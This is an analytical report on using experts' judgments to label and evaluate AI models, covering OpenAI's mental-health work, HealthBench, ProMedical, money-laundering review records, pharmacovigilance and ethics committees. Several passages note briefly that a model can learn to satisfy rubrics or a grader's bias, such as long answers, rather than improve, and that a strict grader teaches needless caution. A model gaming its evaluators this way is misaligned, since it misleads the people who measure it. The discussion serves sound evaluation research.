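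The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it does not fully comply with the taxonomy for its area. In one of the company's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the desired reply, the chatbot takes the user's fear seriously, denies that aircraft can do this, and suggests people to contact.

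OpenAI estimated the 65% to 80% figure from real ChatGPT traffic. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Compliant responses in automated test, before and after | Fall in undesired responses, experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
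| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The experts found a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the headline figure. The two are not directly comparable, because the experts compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. The experts' ratings are still the better evidence, because OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to score it. The model could have learned to satisfy the taxonomies without improving as much by clinicians' judgment. A percentage fall also doesn't show how common bad responses still are, since a 39% fall could be from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

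The rate of bad responses in real traffic is hard to measure because the relevant conversations are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all 100 but also flagged 0.1% of the other messages would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its flags would be right. The measured rate would then depend mostly on ordinary conversations. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

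The results also do not isolate what the clinicians contributed. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It did not report results for a version of the model trained without the clinicians' help.

The experts agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of verdicts. OpenAI calls this fair reliability but does not state how often the experts called a response undesirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they did so half the time, but only between 0.09 and 0.28 if they did so 20% of the time.

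### How OpenAI built HealthBench

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries on HealthBench, a healthcare test for language models released in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Some of the conversations came from a language model and others from people trying to expose a model's weaknesses.

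The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and the grader, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, including any negative points, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose the methotrexate rubric gives 7 points for stating that the dose is weekly, 3 for suggesting a call to the pharmacist and −8 for advising a double dose. A reply that states the weekly schedule but advises a double dose scores (7 − 8) / 10, or −0.1. A negative average over all conversations counts as zero.

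The HealthBench Hard subset has 1,000 conversations that were difficult even for the best models of the time. The HealthBench Consensus subset has 3,671 examples and includes only criteria that a majority of several physicians agreed suited the conversation, as AI News reported.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and tests how well models help clinicians rather than the public. Physicians wrote its 525 conversations while trying out a chat assistant, and each conversation has its own rubric. The tasks cover consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* adds that physicians scored the material at several levels, that about a third of the examples came from red-teaming, and that OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

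This selection makes the scores much lower than they would be in everyday use. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals, scored 59.0 out of 100 on the test. When doctors tried it on 6,924 conversations from their daily work, they rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The two standards also differ, since a safe and accurate reply can still omit half of the items in a rubric.

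### The newest scores

The original HealthBench has become less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), a project that independently re-runs medical benchmarks, dropped HealthBench in November 2026 because it no longer separated models well enough. The project kept HealthBench Professional and ran every conversation eight times per model.

GPT-6 Astra did best in all six medical specialties the project names, with scores from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. Across the ten models ranked highest in the project's overall index, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients but only 47.0 for medical calculations. All ten also did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at diagnosis. Of the six kinds of medical expertise the project compares, safety and ethics had the widest range of scores, from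 21.0 to 62.5, so models with similar overall scores can differ greatly on the questions where a bad answer is most dangerous.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report*, also from November 2026, gives HealthBench results for KMed-31B, a fairly small medical model. On HealthBench Hard, it scored 51.5 when allowed to reason before answering, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.1. On HealthBench Professional, it scored 59.2, behind Claude Opus 5 at 69.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 66.5.

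KMed-31B's developers trained it on rubrics written by language models and tested it on rubrics written by physicians. It scored higher than the model it started from, which had scored only 23.8 on HealthBench Hard and 42.0 on HealthBench Professional. Its accuracy on medical exam questions hardly changed, so it probably learned more about how to answer well, for instance by asking for missing facts, than about medicine. The gain suggests that a developer can raise a model's score on physicians' criteria without asking physicians to write the training rubrics. Part of the gain may come from longer answers, since they tend to meet more criteria and these scores are not adjusted for length.

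### Comparisons with physicians' own answers

OpenAI has compared its models with physicians since the first HealthBench. Physicians who saw the models' answers could improve on those from the September 2024 models but not on those from the April 2025 models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians.

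In a third comparison, published in June 2026, OpenAI asked one group of physicians to write answers without AI and a separate panel to judge them alongside models' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians on every criterion. The model also missed warning signs and failed to ask for missing context less often than the physicians did.

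The panel's verdict is stronger evidence than the rubric scores because it doesn't depend on an automatic grader. But OpenAI does not report whether the panel knew which answers came from physicians, and a model's style can be easy to recognise. All three comparisons also concern written replies, so they show that models write better answers to written questions, but not that they are better at medicine. A physician in a clinic can also examine the patient, ask a follow-up question and notice hesitation.

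### ProMedical: training on expert-checked criteria

Geng and colleagues wanted to train models on the kind of detailed criteria that HealthBench uses for testing. They started with 823,703 medical questions from public data sets and kept 51,990 after removing near-duplicates and questions that were too easy or too obscure. Three language models wrote answers, and a fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a rubric for each question.

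Physicians corrected the rubrics in batches of 500. The team added the corrected rubrics as examples to the instructions for the next batch, so the model would repeat fewer mistakes. By the end, experts accepted 96.4% of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 then applied the rubrics to the answers, and its verdicts matched experts' 93.2% of the time.

This division of labour exists mainly to save experts' time. If an expert needed half an hour to check each question and its answers, checking all 51,990 would take about 26,000 hours, or some 14 years of full-time work. Physicians therefore checked every answer only in a separate test set of 795 questions. They worked independently and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, far higher than the agreement in the physician and psychiatrist studies described earlier. Specific criteria may explain much of the difference, but the answers may also have been easier to judge.

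Each ProMedical rubric has three parts: essential points, bonus points for qualities such as empathy, and safety rules. Geng and colleagues object that simple deductions, as in HealthBench, let a model make up for a dangerous statement with enough good ones. They give each answer this reward instead:

reward = min(essential + α × bonus, 1 + β) − λ × violations

The essential points add up to at most 1, α sets the value of a bonus point, and β is the most that bonus points can add beyond a perfect essential score. The penalty λ for each safety violation is at least 1 + β, so an answer that breaks a safety rule scores at most zero, the minimum for a safe answer. For example, a thorough and friendly reply that tells an arthritis patient to take methotrexate daily cannot outscore a curt but safe one.

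The team trained a reward model to apply the criteria, then used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small general model. On the team's own test, the reward model picked the answer that the physicians' judgments favoured in 86.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. The safety part of that test has only 230 comparisons. After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 22.3% and its compliance with safety rules by 21.7%.

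The trained model also did better on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, than versions trained on two other kinds of feedback, one of which used rubrics too. Geng and colleagues then used their criteria to relabel UltraMedical, an existing collection of medical preferences. A model trained on the new labels reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for the original labels and 79.0% to 80.9% for two rival rubric methods. Judging each criterion separately raised accuracy to 83.6%, compared with 81.3% and 81.6% for the rivals.

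These gains are better evidence for detailed criteria than for physicians' involvement. The team did not train a comparison model on rubrics that no physician had corrected, and KMed-31B improved a great deal with rubrics written by models. GPT-4.1 labelled ProMedical's training data and is also HealthBench's standard grader, so the HealthBench gain may also come from learning what GPT-4.1 rates highly.

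### When the developer chooses the experts and grades the result

OpenAI recruited the physicians, built both HealthBench tests, supplied the graders and published results in which its own models came first. Even when acting honestly, a company in this position could favour physicians who share its idea of a good answer, or reward tendencies its models already have.

In OpenAI's defence, it has published the tests, and others have run them with mixed results. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, even though an OpenAI model did the grading. In *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra led on HealthBench Professional but came fourth in an index of five tests, behind one model from Google and two from Anthropic. The red-teaming may even have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, if the physicians were looking for weaknesses in its own assistant.

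Everyone who repeats the test uses the same rubrics, so repeating it can show that OpenAI calculated the scores fairly, but not that a different group of physicians would have chosen the same criteria. To check this, a medical association or regulator could choose a second group, have it write new rubrics for the same conversations, and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

The objection is more serious for the mental-health work. OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, chose the clinicians and uses the resulting evaluations internally, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

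### When the grader learns from divided experts

The Decoder reported that HealthBench's grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. In the analysis described earlier, physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases, so a grader can meet that standard and still give many verdicts that a particular physician would reject.

Much of this error is harmless for comparing models. Suppose a grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. A model that meets 70% of the criteria would appear to meet 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, and one that meets 60% would appear to meet 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but with tens of thousands of criteria the better model still scores higher. A consistent preference does not cancel out this way. If the grader scores long answers higher, as some physicians may, a wordy model gains on every question,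 and a model trained on the grader's scores would learn to be wordy.

The choice of grader can matter as much as the difference being measured. In OpenAI's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 on HealthBench Professional, about the same as the physicians' 43.7. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* lists a score of 49.3 for a preview version of the model, but it used a different grader and did not adjust for length. Comparing that figure with the physicians' score would wrongly suggest that the model was clearly ahead.

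Developers can reduce the disagreement by taking the majority view of several experts before they fit or test a grader. For *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three general practitioners chose the better of two answers about medical images, and a majority vote settled uncertain cases. The researchers then tested 32 models as judges. Many agreed with the doctors only 50% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and further training on the task improved the results. As evidence of reliability, the paper reports that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of uncertain cases, but this must be true whenever three people choose between two options.

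HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria on which physicians agree. This gives the grader a firmer standard but leaves out the questions that divide physicians, so a model could score perfectly and still handle those questions badly. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that ProMedical also depends on expert consensus and is hard to apply where medical guidelines are unclear.

*ClinConsensus* uses two graders, GPT-5.1 and a smaller model trained under physicians' supervision. A team can focus physicians' time on doubtful cases by sending them the answers on which the graders disagree. It should also send some on which they agree, because both graders may have learned the same mistake. In ProMedical, physicians who checked GPT-4.1's verdicts found that 64% of its errors were acceptable answers marked as violations and 34% were missed violations. Geng and colleagues describe the grader as too lenient,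 but by their own definitions most of its errors came from being too strict. Training with an overly strict grader makes a model needlessly cautious, while an overly lenient one lets dangerous advice through.

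## Rules and review records: compliance officers as a source of labels

A bank's compliance staff already judge software's output routinely, because the law requires banks to look for money laundering. Their work gives the bank a large set of labels at little extra cost, whereas developers of language models have to recruit clinicians to judge answers. However, the bank seldom finds out which of its staff's judgments were right.

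### From an alert to a label

In an example from *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018), monitoring staff flag any single payment above $10,000. They also flag five transfers of $2,000 into a customer's account within 24 hours. Criminals often split a large sum this way to stay below a limit.

A model may then score the alert. At the bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), every payment passes through 70 to 100 fixed rules, and a model gives the alerts from some of the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100. The bank tested two uses for the score. In one, software closed the lowest-scoring alerts and a dedicated team evaluated the closures. In the other, planners used the score to decide which alerts investigators should see first.

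If the alert stays open, an analyst receives the rule or score that triggered it, the surrounding transactions and the bank's guidance. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible decisions: the alert has a harmless explanation, the account should be monitored further, or the case needs deeper investigation. In the 2018 example, an escalated case goes to a more senior analyst at the bank's headquarters, who works with the compliance team to decide whether to report the customer to the authorities and suspend the account.

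For training, developers usually reduce review records to "reported" or "not reported". If an analyst learns that an alert came from five friends paying their shares of a holiday house, the alert is labelled "not reported" and becomes a harmless example. But a payment that nobody reviewed can get the same label.

| How the case ended | Who looked at it | Usual label | Strength of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
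| No rule matched | Nobody | Harmless | Very weak |
| Software closed the alert | Nobody, or a checking team | Harmless | Weak unless somebody checked |
| An analyst closed the alert | One person, often quickly | Harmless | Moderate |
| Headquarters decided not to report | Several people | Harmless | Fairly strong |
| The bank reported the customer | Several people | Suspicious | Strong for suspicion, weak for crime |

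A developer who keeps the first column can later give these cases different weights. One who keeps only the label cannot.

### Why "reported" is a weak label

Banks must report suspicion, which is a much lower standard than proof. An officer who reports an odd payment that turns out to be innocent may have done the job correctly. The label is therefore a good guide to whether that bank would report a payment but a poor guide to whether the payment is money laundering.

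Banks rarely learn whether the reports they file are useful. *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents a tool for generating artificial transaction data, notes that even when a report leads to a conviction, the bank rarely hears about it promptly, if at all. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found a similar lack of feedback. According to its *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies collected figures such as the number of reports that led to investigations, but did not consistently pass them on. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reports that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN has little to tell the banks.

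Officers also have good reason to report too much. Let p be the probability that a payment is criminal, c the cost of an unnecessary report and m the cost of missing a crime. Reporting is the cheaper choice whenever

p > c / (c + m)

If a missed case costs the bank 99 times as much as an unnecessary report, an officer should report any activity with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. Most reports near that threshold would concern innocent customers, and a model trained on the officer's decisions would learn to apply the same threshold.

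The true costs are unknown, but regulators do punish lapses. GAO found in 2020 that US bank supervisors had cited about 23% of the banks they oversaw each year from 2015 to 2018 for violating the reporting law. That figure covers more than missed reports, and only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's whole compliance programme, so it is only indirect evidence that fear drives reporting. *AMLgentex* suggests that caution may be another cause, because investigators who see many false alarms may flag a transaction to be safe. It also describes "neighbour noise", in which accounts close to a launderer's get the wrong label. The launderer's landlord could be mislabelled this way.

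Closed alerts have the opposite problem. A closed alert normally stays closed because no victim complains and the customer has no reason to mention it. If the analyst was wrong, the alert remains in the records as an example of harmless activity.

*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) suggests how much this could matter, although all its payments are simulated. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments receive a confirmed label. Suppose a model flags 100 payments, of which 50 are criminal. If 14.5% of those 50 have confirmed labels, a test would count about 7 as correct and put the model's precision at 7% instead of 50%. The simulation also confirms evasive schemes about half as often as ordinary ones. A model that is good at finding evasive schemes would get less credit than one that finds the same number of ordinary ones, so the labels can rank two models in the wrong order.

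### Models trained on analysts' decisions

Researchers have trained models on these records for years, usually with little data. The review *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study by Zhang and Trubey that used six kinds of model to predict the outcomes of inquiries into 6,113 alarms at an American institution. Another study had only 92 investigated accounts and used active learning to choose which to investigate next. At a third, unnamed bank, about 40 in a million clients had a report against them.

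Some teams look for a better label than "reported". *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass money on. Its labels combine analysts' confirmations with police filings, which add evidence from outside the bank. But police filings can arrive late, so a developer who trains on last month's accounts may label many mules as harmless. Waiting for the filings makes the labels more reliable, but it means training on older data. Analysts can also disagree on borderline cases, and undetected mules are still labeled harmless.

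*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) describes models trained on data from the insurer Fremtind to support refusing a claim instead of producing a report. The researchers also added insurance fraud cases to the training data, because some laundering schemes resemble fraud, and this improved the detection of laundering. An insurer that refuses an honest claim will probably hear about it from the customer, whereas a customer whom a bank reports usually never knows. Refusals should therefore lead to more corrections than reports do, but the harm is more serious when the model is wrong.

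Other work does not use the labels. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) describes them as so scarce and subjective that supervised learning is almost infeasible, and looks for unusual networks of payments instead. The officers' habits then no longer influence training, but somebody still has to decide whether an unusual network is criminal. The hospital in Montreal had the same difficulty with unusual drug orders.

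### Sharing fraud cases among simulated analysts

Software can also decide which analyst should see a case, a form of learning to defer. Testing such software requires many analysts' decisions on the same cases, and banks do not publish these decisions. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated 50 fraud analysts in *FiFAR*.

The simulation starts from a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, each with a known true answer. To create an analyst's decision, a program reverses the true answer with a probability that depends on the application's details and, for many analysts, on a fraud model's score. Some simulated analysts follow the score closely, some rely on only a few details, and some are especially likely to refuse honest customers aged 50 or over.

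The researchers compared using the fraud model alone with two ways of involving analysts. Both ways automatically refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores and sent those with the next-highest scores to analysts. One assigned these applications to analysts at random, while the other used a second model to predict each analyst's mistakes and chose the assignment with the lowest expected loss. A missed fraud counted as much as about 19 wrongly refused customers.

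The table gives the costs for one of the settings, in which analysts could take up to half of the applications. Lower costs are better. The fraud model alone had a cost of 918.

| Available analysts | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 750 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 777 |
| Follow the model's score | 814 | 784 |
| Rely on few details | 764 | 737 |
| Biased against older customers | 712 | 682 |

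Predicting the analysts' mistakes helped only when the analysts were simple to predict. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one. The arrangement with the lowest cost in the table also used the biased group, and it widened the gap between age groups. It wrongly refused older applicants at about four times the rate of younger ones, compared with three times for the model alone.

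A later method, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), did better. It split alerts about equally among nine simulated analysts and one fraud model. The training data had roughly 2,900 past decisions per analyst, with only one analyst's decision for each alert, as a real bank would have. A program then decided the assignments for each batch of alerts together, so that one good analyst did not receive them all.

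In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the fraud model alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.63 for an earlier deferral method and 3.4 for the new one. The new method was clearly best in five of six scenarios and reduced the cost by 8.4% on average. In the sixth, which had the lowest cost for false alarms and the fewest alerts, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the runs, and its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than guessing.

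Both studies are limited by their use of simulated analysts, because the benefit of human review depends on the skill that the researchers gave them. The 2023 paper stresses that a real system would need data from real experts. Money laundering would pose a further problem, since both methods learn from whether each analyst was right, which a bank seldom knows. If the bank used "reported" as the true answer, the program would send cases to the analysts who best follow the bank's reporting habits.

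Selectively assigning alerts can also make good analysts look bad, since the best analysts may get the hardest alerts. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies new training data.

### Corrections in drug safety

In pharmacovigilance, drug companies and regulators collect reports of possible side effects. Staff code each report using a standard vocabulary called MedDRA, judge whether the event was serious, look for duplicate reports and consider whether the drug caused the event. When software proposes the code, their corrections can become labels.

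Coding corrections are usually better labels than money-laundering reports, because the patient's words remain on file and a second person can check the code against them. Judgments about whether a drug caused an event are more like money-laundering reports. Experts often disagree on whether there is enough evidence of a causal link, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), which the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote with regulators, companies and academics.

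Even coding doesn't always have one right answer. If a patient writes "I went dizzy and nearly passed out", one assessor might choose the term for dizziness and another the term for near-fainting. CIOMS warns that counting every neighbouring term as an error may be inappropriate. A developer who counted them all as errors would teach the model one office's preferences.

The right label can also depend on how it will be used. Doubtful pairs of reports are worth labelling as duplicates if a person will check each one, but only near-certain pairs should be labelled that way if software will automatically delete one of the two reports. A model trained on labels meant for human review could cause such software to delete reports that aren't duplicates.

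CIOMS recommends writing down the labelling rules, having several people label some of the same cases, and leaving out labels that followed outdated rules. The people who label test data should preferably not know which model the team is testing. CIOMS also warns of a loop like the one in retraining, in which one model's output can enter the reference standard for the next if nobody records where it came from.

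### Three kinds of human oversight

CIOMS takes its definitions of human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. They apply equally well to the bank.

- Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The analyst who decides each alert is an example.
- Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor its operation. The team that evaluates automatically closed alerts does this.
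- Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. A committee that permits automatic closure has this role.

An analyst in the loop labels every case, though the software may have influenced the label. A team on the loop labels the cases it checks, while a committee in command produces rules and permissions rather than labels.

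Under CIOMS's approach, as in Weber and Taneja's staged release, staff review less as results meet targets set in advance, and more again if results get worse. If software that sorts reports by seriousness starts to miss serious ones, staff could review every report it marks "non-serious" until they understand the problem. For systems that support a human decision, CIOMS wants tests of the person and the software together, but notes that people working in drug safety have little experience with such tests.

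### What the rules require in December 2026

The CIOMS report is advisory, while the best-known legal rule on human review is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. According to CIOMS's summary of the Act, high-risk systems also need high-quality data for training, validation and testing.

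These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Article 14 may not cover the money-laundering alert, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. CIOMS expects that organisations will have to assess drug-safety software case by case, with legal advice where needed.

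The EU's 2025 draft of Annex 22 is more specific about labels, but it concerns the manufacture of medicines, where a model might look for damaged tablets. It asks manufacturers to verify the labels of test data, for instance by having several experts check them independently. It also asks them to keep people who have seen the test data from training the same model. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it must keep records of the operator's review.

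The draft also ruled out generative AI for critical uses, a restriction that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been reassessing, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The software company Scilife reports that the EMA aims to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The annex was still a draft on 19 October, when the consultancy IntuitionLabs last updated its *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

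The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has final guidance on how a manufacturer may change an AI device that is already on the market. The FDA first issued it on 4 December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025. A manufacturer can include a plan for future changes, such as retraining, in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, those changes need no new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

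According to CIOMS, such a plan generally describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Choosing the test in advance makes it harder for a manufacturer to pick labels that make its model look good after seeing the results. But if the planned test uses reviewers' old decisions as the right answers, a retrained model could pass by repeating the reviewers' mistakes.

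### Checking a procedure and judging an output

An auditor can confirm that the analyst opened the customer's file, recorded a reason and met the deadline, but the analyst may have done all of this and still been wrong to close the alert. To judge that decision, somebody has to look at the five transfers again and decide whether the explanation about the holiday house is believable.

Rules tend to require evidence that a procedure was followed, because an inspector can check that without repeating the work. In a pilot like Utah's, a government might demand a contract that requires a professional to approve every case. Even a rule that strict produces useful labels only if the professional actually judges each case and the record includes that judgment.

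Only judgments about outputs can teach a model which payments are suspicious or which code fits a report. A model trained on audit results would learn to recognise complete paperwork instead. Procedural records are still useful for cleaning labels, since a developer could use them to drop every case that an analyst closed without opening the customer's file.

To get better labels, the bank could have a second analyst judge randomly chosen closed alerts without seeing the first analyst's decision. But if 1% of closures were wrong, even a perfect second analyst would find only about ten mistakes in 1,000 reviews, far too few to train a model on.

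## Surveys and document studies: ethics boards and governance committees

Pharmacists and compliance officers judge thousands of individual cases, whereas a committee may reach only a few dozen decisions a year. One decision can set the rules for every order a system handles. But committee decisions rarely come in a form a model can learn from, and whether they are binding depends on the kind of committee.

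| Committee | What it decides | Whether its decision binds |
|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) | Whether a study of people or their data may start, and on what terms | Yes, researchers may not start without approval |
| Clinical ethics committee | What to recommend in a hard case, such as whether to continue life support | Usually not, since the doctor and the patient or family decide |
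| Hospital AI governance committee | Whether the hospital may buy or use a system, and under what conditions | Within the hospital, if its executives have given the committee that power |
| Developer's advisory council | What to advise a company about its products | No, unless the company has agreed otherwise |

A clinical ethics committee would become involved in a methotrexate order only if, say, a patient insisted on a dose the doctor thought dangerous. *Ethical challenges assessed in the clinical ethics Committee of Psychiatry* describes a committee that serves nine Danish psychiatric hospitals. Its members include clinicians, a lawyer, a priest, a philosopher, a patient and a relative. Licensing boards, such as the Utah Medical Licensing Board, instead regulate the people who practise a profession.

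A committee can influence a model in four ways. A developer can train the model on the committee's rulings or have another model grade answers against the committee's written principles. The committee can also limit what the system handles, and it can approve or withdraw the whole system.

### A model trained on ethics cases

To learn from rulings, a model needs many cases described in the same terms. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, tried to meet this need with METHAD, a program that advises whether to go ahead with a treatment. They based it on three widely used principles of medical ethics: doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy. They left out a fourth, justice, because countries disagree about how to distribute care fairly.

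A user enters 20 facts and judgments about each case.

- **The starting point:** the patient's present health and the likely course without treatment.
- **Beneficence:** how much the treatment could lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely this is, and which of the two the patient values more.
- **Non-maleficence:** how much the treatment could shorten or worsen the patient's life, how likely this is, and how much risk the patient accepts.
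- **Autonomy:** what the patient wants, whether the patient is an adult, and how capable the patient is of deciding, on a four-step scale. If that capacity is impaired, the program also asks how well an advance directive fits the decision, or how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

The program processes these inputs in a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as "autonomy". METHAD's network has 21 nodes and 54 connections, and each connection has a weight. At every step, a node takes a new value:

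new value = S(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the values of the nodes that influence it, the w's are the weights, and S is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats the step until the values settle, then reads its recommendation from an output node, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly in favour.

A genetic algorithm found the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the labels, combines them into new sets and occasionally changes a weight at random.

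Meier and colleagues needed labels to train their program. They rejected court judgments because the law and ethics can differ, and public surveys because they cannot capture the detail of a clinical case. They instead used the kind of case that clinical ethics committees review, taking 69 from seven casebooks. Many of the books suggested a solution, which became the label. For the remaining cases, the ethics team at the researchers' institute specified what a committee would most likely decide. The labels are therefore mostly textbook answers and forecasts, not records of committees' actual decisions. The researchers also added copies of the cases with one input changed at a time, so that the program could learn which facts mattered.

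The researchers trained models on two thirds of the cases and tested them on the remaining third. They did this for three different splits, with ten models for each.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement with the label in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
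| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 75% |

Agreement was 92% on the training cases, so the program did much worse on cases it had not seen. With only 69 cases, an overall figure of 75% is compatible with true agreement between about 65% and 85%. How good 75% is depends on how the labels were split. If 60% of them had favoured treatment, a program that always recommended treatment would have scored 60%.

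METHAD's most instructive failure involved competent patients who refuse life-saving treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline a blood transfusion. At first, the program leaned much too far towards treating them against their will. Many training cases paired a large benefit and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the program had not learned that a refusal can outweigh these. The researchers added more examples in which autonomy settled the matter, so the 92% for refusals partly reflects this targeted fix. A fixed rule against treating competent adults who refuse would be more dependable than learned weights, much as a one-line rule suits daily methotrexate, but someone would still have to judge whether the patient is competent.

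Two doctors who rate a patient's capacity or quality of life differently may get different advice from METHAD, so doctors make part of the ethical judgment before the program begins its calculation. Meier and colleagues suggest using METHAD for teaching and for informal guidance in cases that would not go to a committee. They do not intend it to run unsupervised.

### When ethics committees disagree

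Another problem with using real rulings is that two committees may judge the same case differently. Research ethics committees provide a way to test this, because a study run at many hospitals has often needed approval at each one. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed one observational study through review at 43 sites of the US veterans' health system. One board exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a shortened review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

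Nearly all the boards agreed that the study could go ahead, but two boards picked at random would have handled it the same way only 56% of the time. A developer using their files would therefore have found fairly consistent labels for whether the study was acceptable, but the labels for how much scrutiny it needed would have depended on which board's files were used. The study was also low-risk, and a more contentious one might have divided the boards on approval too.

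Most federally funded American studies that run at several sites now go to only one ethics board for review. This avoids contradictory rulings, but it also removes the second opinions that would show how much boards' judgments differ.

Meier and colleagues used casebooks instead of their own hospital's records to reduce local influence. Mixing sources helps if committees differ by accident, but if they differ because their laws differ, a model trained on the mixture may learn a compromise that is wrong in every jurisdiction. A developer would do better to record each committee's jurisdiction and train on cases from places with similar rules.

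A ruling can also hide disagreement within a committee, unless the minutes record the vote and the minority's reasons. Those reasons may be more useful than the vote count, because members who have debated a case together no longer give independent opinions.

### Written principles as a training signal

Principles can influence many more examples than rulings can. A developer gives a language model a written principle and two answers to the same question, and the model picks the answer that follows the principle better. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, called "constitutional AI", in 2022. If the language model makes 100,000 comparisons, changing one sentence of the principles could alter thousands of its choices.

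A language model drafted the ProMedical criteria described earlier, which were published in 2026, and physicians corrected them. Outside clinicians similarly reviewed guides that OpenAI had written. Reviewing a draft saves professionals time, but people find it easier to correct a bad rule than to notice that one is missing.

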